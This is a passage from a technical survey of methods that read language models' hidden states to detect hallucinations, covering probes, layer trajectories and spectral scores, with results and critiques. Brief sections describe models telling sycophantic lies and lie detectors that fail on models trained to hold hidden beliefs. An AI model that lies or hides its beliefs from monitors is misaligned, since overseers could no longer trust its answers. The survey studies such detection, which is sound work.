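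A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. In "The capital is Canberra, as most people know", a probe that reads the hidden state at "Canberra" should therefore usually do better than one that reads it at the end of the sentence.

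### Estimating semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from a hidden state of one separately generated answer. Training needs no reference answers, and the trained probe can be run without sampling extra answers.

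When models gave short answers to questions from four question sets, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes that read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse. These question-only probes can help a system decide whether to answer, but they score only the question.

Part of this success may come from the form of the questions. One of the sets, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no biomedical questions, whose answers can have few different meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues think this explains why the probes for one model did very well on BioASQ even at early layers. Question form cannot explain another of their results. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's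 estimated probability of high entropy fell from around 0.9, even though the probe's training data included no such passages.

These probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the training and test questions came from the same set. On new question sets, their AUROC averaged 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn which topics in the training set the model knows well, which helps little on other question sets. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

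### Invented names and dates in long answers

A single score is of limited use for a long answer that mixes true and false details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) therefore scores every token as the model writes it. It looks for invented entities, such as people, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

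To get labels, they prompted models for detailed answers on many subjects, including biographies, scientific references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or having insufficient information. The last two labels counted as hallucinations, so a real but obscure person could be counted as one.

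A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (81%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure produced the long-answer labels for both training and testing, so a probe could score well partly by learning Claude's mistakes.

The probe applies the logistic formula above to each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training starts by treating each token separately and gradually shifts to this maximum, because the error may lie in only part of an entity, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights, so unlike the linear probe, it can change what the model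 writes.

Obeso and colleagues focused on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of their probes and of two output-based scores. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and TriviaQA contains short trivia questions. The training data included both kinds of prompt. The probes were not trained on HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH (competition problems).

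| Test set and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
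| MATH, 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, both probes clearly beat entropy, and they did as well on medical questions as on the kind of prompt they were trained on. Results on LongFact were similar for three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 for the LoRA probes.

The linear probe's lead is less consistent elsewhere. With the smaller Llama model, token entropy beat it on trivia and semantic entropy slightly beat it on mathematics. The mathematical solutions contain no entities to score, so the researchers gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens. That maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, and harder problems often need longer solutions, so length may explain some of the probe's apparent transfer to mathematics.

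An AUROC near 0.87 still leaves many errors. On LongFact, the linear probe for the 70B model caught 65% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. If 10 of the 100 entities in an answer were hallucinated, it would catch six or seven and wrongly flag nine supported ones. When Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe to stop the model from answering risky factual questions, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

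Two further experiments suggest what the probes detect. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many short examples they had. On trivia, the long-answer probes came within 0.05 of the short-answer probes. The researchers also passed one model's text through a second model and applied the second model's LoRA probe. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe scored text from its own model. Much of the signal must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text, not just to the model that wrote it.

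### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe can also predict the right answer, and a monitor can compare this prediction with the model's output. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this idea on a synthetic task. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight actions, in the form "river: paint", adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asks for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs change in every trial, so the model can't answer from facts it learned in training.

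When the models answered incorrectly, a linear probe could sometimes still recover the right action from the hidden state. Its median accuracy on these failures was 29% across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. The researchers turned this into the score

$$c = \begin{cases} +q & \text{if the probe and the model give the same action}\\ -q & \text{if they differ,}\end{cases}$$

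where $q$ is the probe's confidence in its own prediction. If the probe predicts "paint" with a confidence of 0.9 and the model answers "carve", the score is −0.9, which suggests an error.

The researchers compared this score with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the logits of its two leading actions. Across 16 models, the score's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence. They then froze the probes of six models and changed the test prompts in three ways, using new words, new distracting prose or a different amount of distraction. Averaged over the three changes, the score's AUROC was still 0.100 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.136. The same six models had an average advantage of 0.120 on the original prompts, so the frozen probes lost little of their advantage when the prompts changed.

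When two changes occurred together, the advantage turned negative for one of the six models, the one with the smallest advantage to begin with. The advantage was also measured against a fairly weak baseline. On the original prompts, the score beat the entropy of the model's distribution over actions by only 0.025, with a confidence interval that included zero. Without the comparison to the output, the probe's confidence added just 0.003 over the model's own confidence, so nearly all of the gain comes from checking whether the probe and the model agree.

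This method suits cases where the answer is in the prompt and is one word from a known list. But many hallucinations occur because the model lacks the fact, and in those cases the hidden state contains no right answer to recover.

### Probes that fail on new data

Orgad and colleagues raised an early objection to the idea of a general truth detector. They trained probes to detect errors in four models across ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. The probes predicted errors on those datasets little better than the models' output logits did, except between tasks that require similar skills. A high score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on another. But a failed transfer does not prove that the model lacks a common representation of truth, because the probe may have learned something more specific.

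*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested this possibility in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or events in fiction, worked well on the others. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement would go against what the user expected. A single linear probe trained on all these cases, however, performed well on each. The model therefore has directions that work across domains, but training a probe on one domain may not find them.

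This may help explain why the entity probes transferred so well to medical text. Their roughly 25,000 training examples covered many subjects, and the medical test involved the same kind of falsehood, an invented detail in a long answer. Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer almost perfectly from how closely two probes' directions aligned, if they gave more weight to the directions along which the test data varied most. This calculation is of limited help to someone deploying a monitor in a new domain, because it requires a probe already trained on labelled data from that domain.

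When a trained probe works in a new domain, it may partly be detecting the model's uncertainty rather than whether the answer is true. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated the model's probability was on one answer. Like semantic entropy, such a signal misses errors that the model makes with confidence.

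Deliberate falsehoods are a harder test. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the lying. The three that used hidden states or output probabilities became much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had used such reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. These results don't measure ordinary hallucination, where the model need not represent its answer as false.

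### Truth probes and assumed personas

Even when a probe transfers well, its readings may change with the role a model is playing. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and truth probe readings also shifted towards "true". A monitor that relied on such a probe could miss these falsehoods.

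Ghosh then removed the probed truth directions from the hidden states, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated strongly with that answer (0.82 to 0.94), but its direction accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect. Most of the persona's influence on the answer must therefore act through something in the model other than these directions.

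The finding is evidence against treating a truth probe as a readout of a fixed belief that determines what the model says. Probes may still be useful for predicting errors in ordinary question answering, since a signal can predict an error without causing it. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes. Ying and colleagues found at least five mutually perpendicular directions that each separate true from false statements across domains. If Ghosh's intervention left some of those directions in place, they could still have influenced the answer.

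Some probed directions have more influence. When the action predicted by their probe differed from the model's answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards the predicted action, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. Their probe identified a specific answer, whereas a truth probe only classifies an answer as true or false. Ying and colleagues found a similar contrast between truth directions. Intervening on domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while intervening on the general direction slightly reduced performance.

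## How the hidden state moves from layer to layer

A lens converts the hidden state at each layer into a prediction, and most probes use the hidden state from one layer. Other methods score the hidden state's path through the layers, using how far it moves, at what angle, and which part of the model moves it. If the path contains information about errors, such a score should either outperform a probe on one well-chosen layer or do about as well without labels.

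### Distance and angle without training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no labels. Their method, Chain-of-Embedding, waits for the complete answer and averages the hidden states of its tokens at each layer. This leaves one vector per layer, from the embedding $h_0$ to the last layer $h_L$. For any two of these vectors it computes a distance and an angle:

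$$M(a,b)=\|b-a\|, \qquad A(a,b)=\arccos\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

This is not the turning angle between successive steps. It compares two positions as seen from the origin. The simpler of the two scores adds up the distances and subtracts the angles, each relative to its value between the first and last vectors:

$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right).$$

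The distance part is the length-to-chord ratio divided by the number of layers, so it grows as the path winds. The other score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow in a plane with length $M$ and direction $A$, and measures the length of the average arrow:

$$\text{CoE-C}=\frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})\,e^{iA(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}\right|.$$

This formula uses the raw step sizes, without dividing by the distance from start to end. Two invented paths through a model with two layers show how the scores behave:

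| Path | Distances | Angles | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (1,1), (0,2) | 1, 1.41 | 45°, 45° | 0.04 | 1.21 |
| (1,0), (3,3), (0,2) | 3.61, 3.16 | 45°, 45° | 1.01 | 3.38 |

The two paths share their endpoints and angles, but the second passes farther from the origin, and both of its scores are higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a right answer. They argue by analogy with human thought, where careful reasoning takes a less direct route than a snap judgement. In Qwen2-7B, the paths for right answers had longer detours on average and smaller angles between layers.

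The two features may largely reflect the same fact, that the middle states of wrong answers lay closer to the origin. The paper attributes their larger angles to this. Averaging over tokens could itself produce this difference in distance. Components that vary randomly from token to token cancel more thoroughly when averaged over a longer answer, so the averaged state's distance from the origin depends partly on the length of the answer. The study's ten baselines did not include answer length.

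The main experiment covered seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and six datasets in four domains. The table shows the average AUROC across models for each domain, next to the best baseline.

| Domain | Best baseline | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 (token entropy) | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.552 (token entropy) | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.561 (agreement among several answers) | 0.637 | 0.639 |
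| Reading comprehension | 0.593 (spread of several answers' hidden states) | 0.665 | 0.650 |

Averaged across models, both scores outperform the other methods in every domain, but not for every model. On mathematics with Mistral-7B, for example, agreement among several answers reached an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.722 for CoE-C. Outside mathematics, the AUROC is about 0.64, so the score misranks roughly one in three pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It could at most contribute to a decision alongside other evidence.

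The worst result was on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, where CoE-R scored 0.384, worse than guessing. The distance feature alone scored 0.749, but the angle feature scored 0.289, so correct answers tended to have larger angles than wrong ones in this model. A method without labels has to fix in advance whether high or low values signal an error. If that relationship reverses in a new model, noticing it requires checking a set of answers by hand, which means using the labels the method was designed to avoid.

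CoE-C still had an AUROC of 0.772 in the same case, mainly because it depends mostly on the distance feature. The researchers tested the features separately on four models. On three of them, CoE-C stayed within 0.024 of the distance feature alone in every domain. On the fourth, Llama2-7B, combining the features raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.509 to 0.636.

Computing the score took only about a millisecond with Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, after the model had spent 12.6 seconds generating an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with 10.3 seconds for calculating output probabilities, but a system that samples its tokens has already calculated those probabilities while generating the answer.

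### Where each update comes from

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what moves the hidden state at each layer, rather than how far it moves. A layer's update combines what attention brings in from other tokens with what the MLP adds. Many researchers think models store facts in the MLP. If a model hallucinates because it draws on the wrong source, the balance between attention and the MLP might reveal the error.

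Comparing the sizes of the two contributions would be the obvious approach. But the MLP works on a state that already includes attention's contribution, so part of its output may only amplify what attention brought. The researchers therefore compare directions. For token $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in its hidden state at a layer, and let $x_j$ be the hidden state of token $j$ at the same layer. They compute

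$$p_{ij}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|}$$

for every token in the context and apply a softmax, which gives a distribution over the tokens towards which the update points. A second distribution shows where attention looked, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions over the 20 tokens that received the most attention.

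Suppose attention gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update points towards them with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.01 bits, and attention seems to explain the update. If the update's weights are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.37 bits, which the researchers take as a sign that the MLP dominated.

They average the score over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, then feed these numbers to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. Unlike Chain-of-Embedding, this network is trained on labelled answers. The researchers drew 10,000 examples from each of four question sets, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The strongest baseline overall was SAPLMA, a classifier with about 110,000 parameters that takes the hidden state at a chosen layer as input.

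| Model and detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ICR Probe | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3-8B, ICR Probe | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.798 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3-8B, SAPLMA | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.765 |

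The ICR Probe won ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average lead of 0.025, and lost on TriviaQA in two models. Most of the other baselines, which included perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy probes, did worse than SAPLMA.

Replacing the attention distribution with a uniform one makes the score measure only how concentrated the update is on a few tokens. With this change, the AUROC for Gemma-2 was still between 0.772 and 0.799 on the four sets. Most of the signal therefore doesn't depend on the comparison between attention and the MLP, which adds between 0.03 and 0.06. In Qwen2.5, the raw ICR score at layer 11 alone, without any classifier, had an AUROC of 0.769 on HaluEval, compared with 0.800 for the trained network that reads all the layers.

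Transfer between question sets was uneven. In Gemma-2, the ICR Probe's AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% on a different question set, slightly less than SAPLMA's 10.2%. In Llama-3, probes trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA scored 0.566 and 0.593 on TriviaQA, although the paper describes all its transfer results for this model as above 0.6.

Averaging over tokens also limits the probe's use during generation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied it to single tokens in a few answers. In the false answer "18.5 hectares", it gave "hectares" a 0.04 probability of being sound but gave the digit "8" a probability of 0.99. They conclude that the score is informative for key words and mostly noise elsewhere.

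### How good is one well-chosen layer?

An average lead of 0.025 over a single-layer classifier has to be weighed against how much that classifier's score depends on the choice of layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and compared rules for choosing a layer on five question sets. For Llama, the average AUROC ranged from 0.603 with the worst rule to 0.725 with the best. A trajectory method could easily appear better than a single-layer probe just because the probe uses a poor layer.

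Their own rule uses intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space with thousands of coordinates. To estimate it, the researchers take the hidden states of many answers at one layer and find each point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. In a cloud of dimension $d$, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ has the probability density

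$$f(\mu)=d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu\ge 1.$$

Half of the ratios of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance then exceed $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension and 1.07 in ten. In a high-dimensional cloud, the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first, so we can estimate the dimension by fitting $d$ to the observed ratios.

The estimate often peaks in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the end. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the late one reflects wording. Their rule, FEPoID, picks the first peak but skips it if the estimate then climbs steadily to a higher value over the next few layers.

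| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak (FEPoID) | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Straightest token trajectory | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |

On questions, the rule does little better than training a classifier at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. For Llama, the rule averages 0.7253 and the alternative 0.7250. The rule is also faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers compared with 30, but the difference would matter for few projects. Its advantage is clearer on summaries. On both tasks, the classifier still needs labels, and the rule picks one layer for the whole dataset. Intrinsic dimension in this form describes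 a collection of answers, so it can help someone set up a monitor but can't flag an individual answer.

The same study found that reading the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, instead of at the last token, improved every method on average, including the entropy baselines. The change helped Llama much more than Mistral. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes contradicting or repeating itself until it reached the 30-token limit, while Mistral usually stopped by itself. Chain-of-Embedding and the ICR Probe both average over the whole answer, so a rambling ending would also affect their scores.

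### Do true statements follow smoother paths?

Mir (2025) hypothesizes in *The Geometry of Truth* that true statements follow smooth paths that converge on their meaning, while hallucinations oscillate and drift. This seems to conflict with Chain-of-Embedding, where correct answers followed more winding paths.

The method, Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, averages the hidden states of a statement at each layer of GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. A separate sentence encoder turns the statement into a vector. Two small trained networks map the layer's vector and the encoder's vector into a shared space, where the method measures their cosine similarity $s$, called the alignment. For true statements, training minimises $(1-s)^2$, which pulls the alignment towards 1. For false statements, it minimises $\max(0, s+\delta)^2$, which pushes the alignment below $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is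 a small margin such as 0.2.

The paper defines its "ground-truth embedding" as the encoder's vector for the statement under test, even when that statement is false. For "Water boils at 150°C at sea level", the encoder receives exactly that sentence. The detector therefore needs no reference answer at run time, but it does need a training set of statements labelled true or false. It is a trained classifier that uses two representations of the same text, so users should expect it to have the same trouble as other probes with new domains and new kinds of falsehood.

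The measurements do not support the hypothesis about shape. Mir reports these averages for true and false statements in the shared space:

| Measure | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at the last layer | 0.855 | −0.285 |
| Average step size | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Cosine between successive steps | 0.342 | 0.342 |

The paths for true and false statements have the same speed and bend by the same amount, and both score above 0.996 on a separate measure of smoothness. Only the alignment differs strongly, and training sets the alignment directly. Mir finds that the alignment oscillates somewhat more across layers for false statements, but this is a fluctuation in the trained score, since the path as a whole bends no more. Mir acknowledges that speed and smoothness don't separate the classes and attributes the signal to the direction of movement towards truth. Given how the encoder's vector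 is defined, that direction is whatever the two networks learned from the labels.

Mir reports an AUROC of 0.959 on 1,000 statements, about half of them true, but the training log shows a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73 on validation data. The networks were trained on 800 of the 1,000 statements, and including those in the AUROC calculation could explain the gap. The statements also came from datasets rather than GPT-2's own output, so the result provides little evidence about detecting a model's errors as it generates text.

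### Fixed points, attractors and basins

Other work borrows the vocabulary of dynamical systems, the mathematics of rules applied over and over. Take the rule

$$f(x)=\frac{3x-x^3}{2}.$$

Starting from 0.5, the rule gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then values ever closer to 1. Starting from −0.5, the values are the same with a minus sign and approach −1. The fixed points, which the rule leaves unchanged, are −1, 0 and 1. Both 1 and −1 are also attractors, which means that nearby values move toward them. Zero is not an attractor, because any value slightly off zero moves away from it. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting values that approach it. All values between 0 and 1 belong to the basin of 1.

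Cherukuri and Varshney apply this picture to layers. They propose that a hallucination occurs when the hidden state falls into a basin around the average state for uninformative inputs. If each later layer is contractive, meaning that it multiplies the distance to this centre by a factor below 1, the state can't leave the basin. The state loses most of the information that distinguished its prompt from others, so the model would produce fluent text that has little to do with the question.

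The argument is valid if the layers contract, but the paper assumes that they do. In one proof, the factor by which a layer stretches distances is at most $L_{\mathrm{LN}}(1+L_A+L_F)$, where the three constants are the corresponding limits for normalisation, attention and the MLP. With values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the bound is 1.26, which allows expansion. Cherukuri and Varshney say that a suitable radius brings the factor below 1, but a smaller region only helps if the layer already contracts close to the centre. The proof also normalises the state after each layer's sum, whereas most current models normalise the inputs to attention and the MLP.

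An ordinary transformer has no literal fixed point across layers, because each layer is a different function and the centre moves from layer to layer. It also has only a few dozen layers, and a result about infinitely many layers does not apply directly to a model with 16.

### Basins fitted to labels

In their experiments, Cherukuri and Varshney estimate the basins from labelled answers rather than deriving them from the theory. Using 70% of the data, they compute one average hidden state for answers labelled factual and another for answers labelled hallucinated. They then score each remaining answer by its distance to the factual average divided by its distance to the hallucinated one, which makes the method a simple trained classifier. A high AUROC shows that the two groups have different averages at some layer, which could be true whether or not anything pulls the states into a basin.

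| Task | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 0.912–1.000 | – | – |
| HaluEval (short questions) | 0.727–0.986 | 0.571 | 0.704 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.607–0.771 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.515–0.728 | – | – |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.508–0.681 | – | – |

According to the paper, basins form when a question has one right answer, and blur when many answers are valid or when the model has learned a misconception. The small models fit this pattern, but the two larger models reverse it. Their results range from near chance to moderate on short questions and are best on misconceptions, where the theory predicts overlap. The results for the larger models come from only 1,000 examples per task, but the gap is far too large for sample size alone to explain.

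The hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B separated the two groups of MuSiQue answers with an AUROC of 1.000 after the first layer. One layer is hardly enough to combine several facts and recognise a false conclusion, so the perfect scores more likely reflect a surface difference between the groups, such as length or format.

The theory also gives a lower bound on the variance of factual states relative to hallucinated ones, and this bound grows with the number of valid answers. The measured ratio for Llama-3.2-1B instead falls, from 4.55 and 10 on the two sets of single-answer questions to 1.45 on summaries. These numbers don't strictly contradict the bound, because its constant depends on how tightly the hallucinated states cluster, but a bound this flexible predicts little. For misconceptions, the paper divides the hallucinated states into several basins with K-means clustering, which splits any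 set of points into the requested number of regions, whether or not they form natural groups.

Cherukuri and Varshney also pushed factual states towards the average hallucinated state during generation, and the probability of hallucination rose more than when they pushed in a random direction. They measured this probability on five prompts, with a classifier trained on the same kind of hidden states. Moving a state towards the average of one class tends to raise a classifier's score for that class, whether or not the text becomes less accurate. Fact-checking the resulting answers would be a better test.

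### When the same layers run again

A hidden state can literally converge in models that feed it back through the same layers. If $z_{t+1}=f(z_t)$ and the steps shrink to zero, the state has reached a fixed point, which further passes do not change.

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two models close to this case. Both are versions of GPT-2 that solve school mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. They pass the last hidden state back in as the next input six times and then answer. The match with a repeated rule is only approximate, because each pass can also attend to the earlier ones. The researchers compared successive step sizes with

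$$\lambda_t=\ln\frac{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|}{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|}.$$

If a step of length 4 is followed by one of length 2, $\lambda_t$ is −0.69, and the path is contracting. If a step of length 1 is followed by one of length 3, $\lambda_t$ is 1.10, and the path is expanding.

The two models differed because of how they were trained. CODI, which learns by imitating a version of itself that writes out its reasoning, contracted at every step. COCONUT, which learns by gradually replacing written reasoning with hidden states, expanded sharply at the third step. Additional training that tied each hidden step to a written step strengthened CODI's contraction and removed COCONUT's expansion. Duraipandian and colleagues suggest that the expansion may mean the model is exploring several solutions, but say causal experiments are needed to confirm this.

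They also caution that shrinking steps are consistent with convergence to a stable region but do "not necessarily imply convergence toward a correct solution". Convergence can even be a fault. When developers increase the number of hidden steps in such models, training can become unstable and the states can collapse into near-copies of one another that no longer carry distinct content.

In the rule with attractors at 1 and −1, suppose 1 stands for the right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The paths from 0.5 and −0.5 take steps of exactly the same size, so a monitor cannot distinguish them with any score based on step sizes. It would also have to read where the path ended, which a probe on a single hidden state already does.

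## How widely an answer's hidden states spread

Some scores measure how widely the hidden states of all an answer's tokens spread at one layer. Unlike step sizes and angles, which describe how one hidden state leads to the next, these scores usually ignore token order. Some researchers expect false answers to have a wider spread, because the model represents both the claim and evidence against it. Others expect a narrower spread, because a false answer carries little information.

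### The eigenvalues of an answer

Suppose an answer has $m$ tokens. Stacking their hidden states as rows gives a matrix $H$, and multiplying $H$ by its transpose gives the Gram matrix $G = HH^{\top}$, which contains the dot product of every pair of states. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ of $G$ is the amount of the states' total squared length that lies along one of $m$ perpendicular directions. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the singular values of $H$. If all states point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are zero. If the states are equally long and perpendicular to one another, all eigenvalues are equal.

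Two scores summarise these eigenvalues. Sriramanan et al. (2024), in *LLM-Check*, proposed the hidden score as a cheap detector that needs only one answer. Matrix entropy comes from work on how models represent text, such as *Layer by Layer* (2025). In the versions used here,

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\lambda_i, \qquad \mathrm{ME}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i\ln q_i, \qquad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

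Matrix entropy is calculated like token entropy, but with eigenvalue shares instead of probabilities and natural logarithms instead of base 2. Four shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use. The effective rank is 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

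Answers of two tokens show how the scores differ:

| Hidden states | Eigenvalues | Matrix entropy | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) | 1.8, 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.51 |
| (2, 0), (1.6, 1.2) | 7.2, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Both scores fall when the second state turns towards the first. Doubling the length of both states leaves the matrix entropy unchanged but raises the hidden score above that of the perpendicular pair, so the hidden score depends on the states' length as well as their spread.

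The hidden score can also be interpreted token by token, because the product of the eigenvalues equals the product of each token's squared distance from the nearest combination of the earlier tokens' states. In the second row, the first state has length 1 and the second lies 0.6 from the line through the first, so the product is 1² × 0.6² = 0.36, the same as 1.8 × 0.2. A token that mostly repeats earlier content adds a small distance and lowers the average.

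### D-Score and its inequality

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, count only the directions whose singular values are close to the largest one, $\sigma_1$. Their introduction and their formal definition disagree about the condition. The introduction describes singular values "close to the leading one" but prints $\sigma_1/\sigma_i > \tau$, which only small singular values satisfy. The definition has the opposite inequality:

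$$D_\tau = \text{the number of } i \text{ for which } \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i}\le\tau, \qquad \tau>1.$$

If the singular values are 10, 8, 5 and 1 and $\tau = 3$, the ratios of the largest value to each value are 1, 1.25, 2 and 10. The definition then gives a score of 3, while the condition in the introduction gives 1. The definition fits the verbal description, the proof and the algorithm, so the introduction almost certainly contains a misprint.

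Raimondi and colleagues expect hallucinated text to score higher. They prove that if a false claim adds $q$ strong directions perpendicular to those already present, the score rises by at least $q$. They assume without proof that false claims add such directions, and they call this assumption idealised.

They tested the score on FAVA, a set of model outputs with annotated factual errors, and on summaries from RAGTruth, whose annotators checked each text against its source. The table gives AUROCs.

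| Model | FAVA, hidden score | FAVA, D-Score | RAGTruth, hidden score | RAGTruth, D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.602 |

D-Score usually outperforms the hidden score, but both are weak. At a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of sound texts, D-Score detects only 12% to 18% of hallucinated ones. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the hidden score detects more at that threshold, 16% against 13%. The results are also somewhat inflated because Raimondi and colleagues report them at the best layer for each model.

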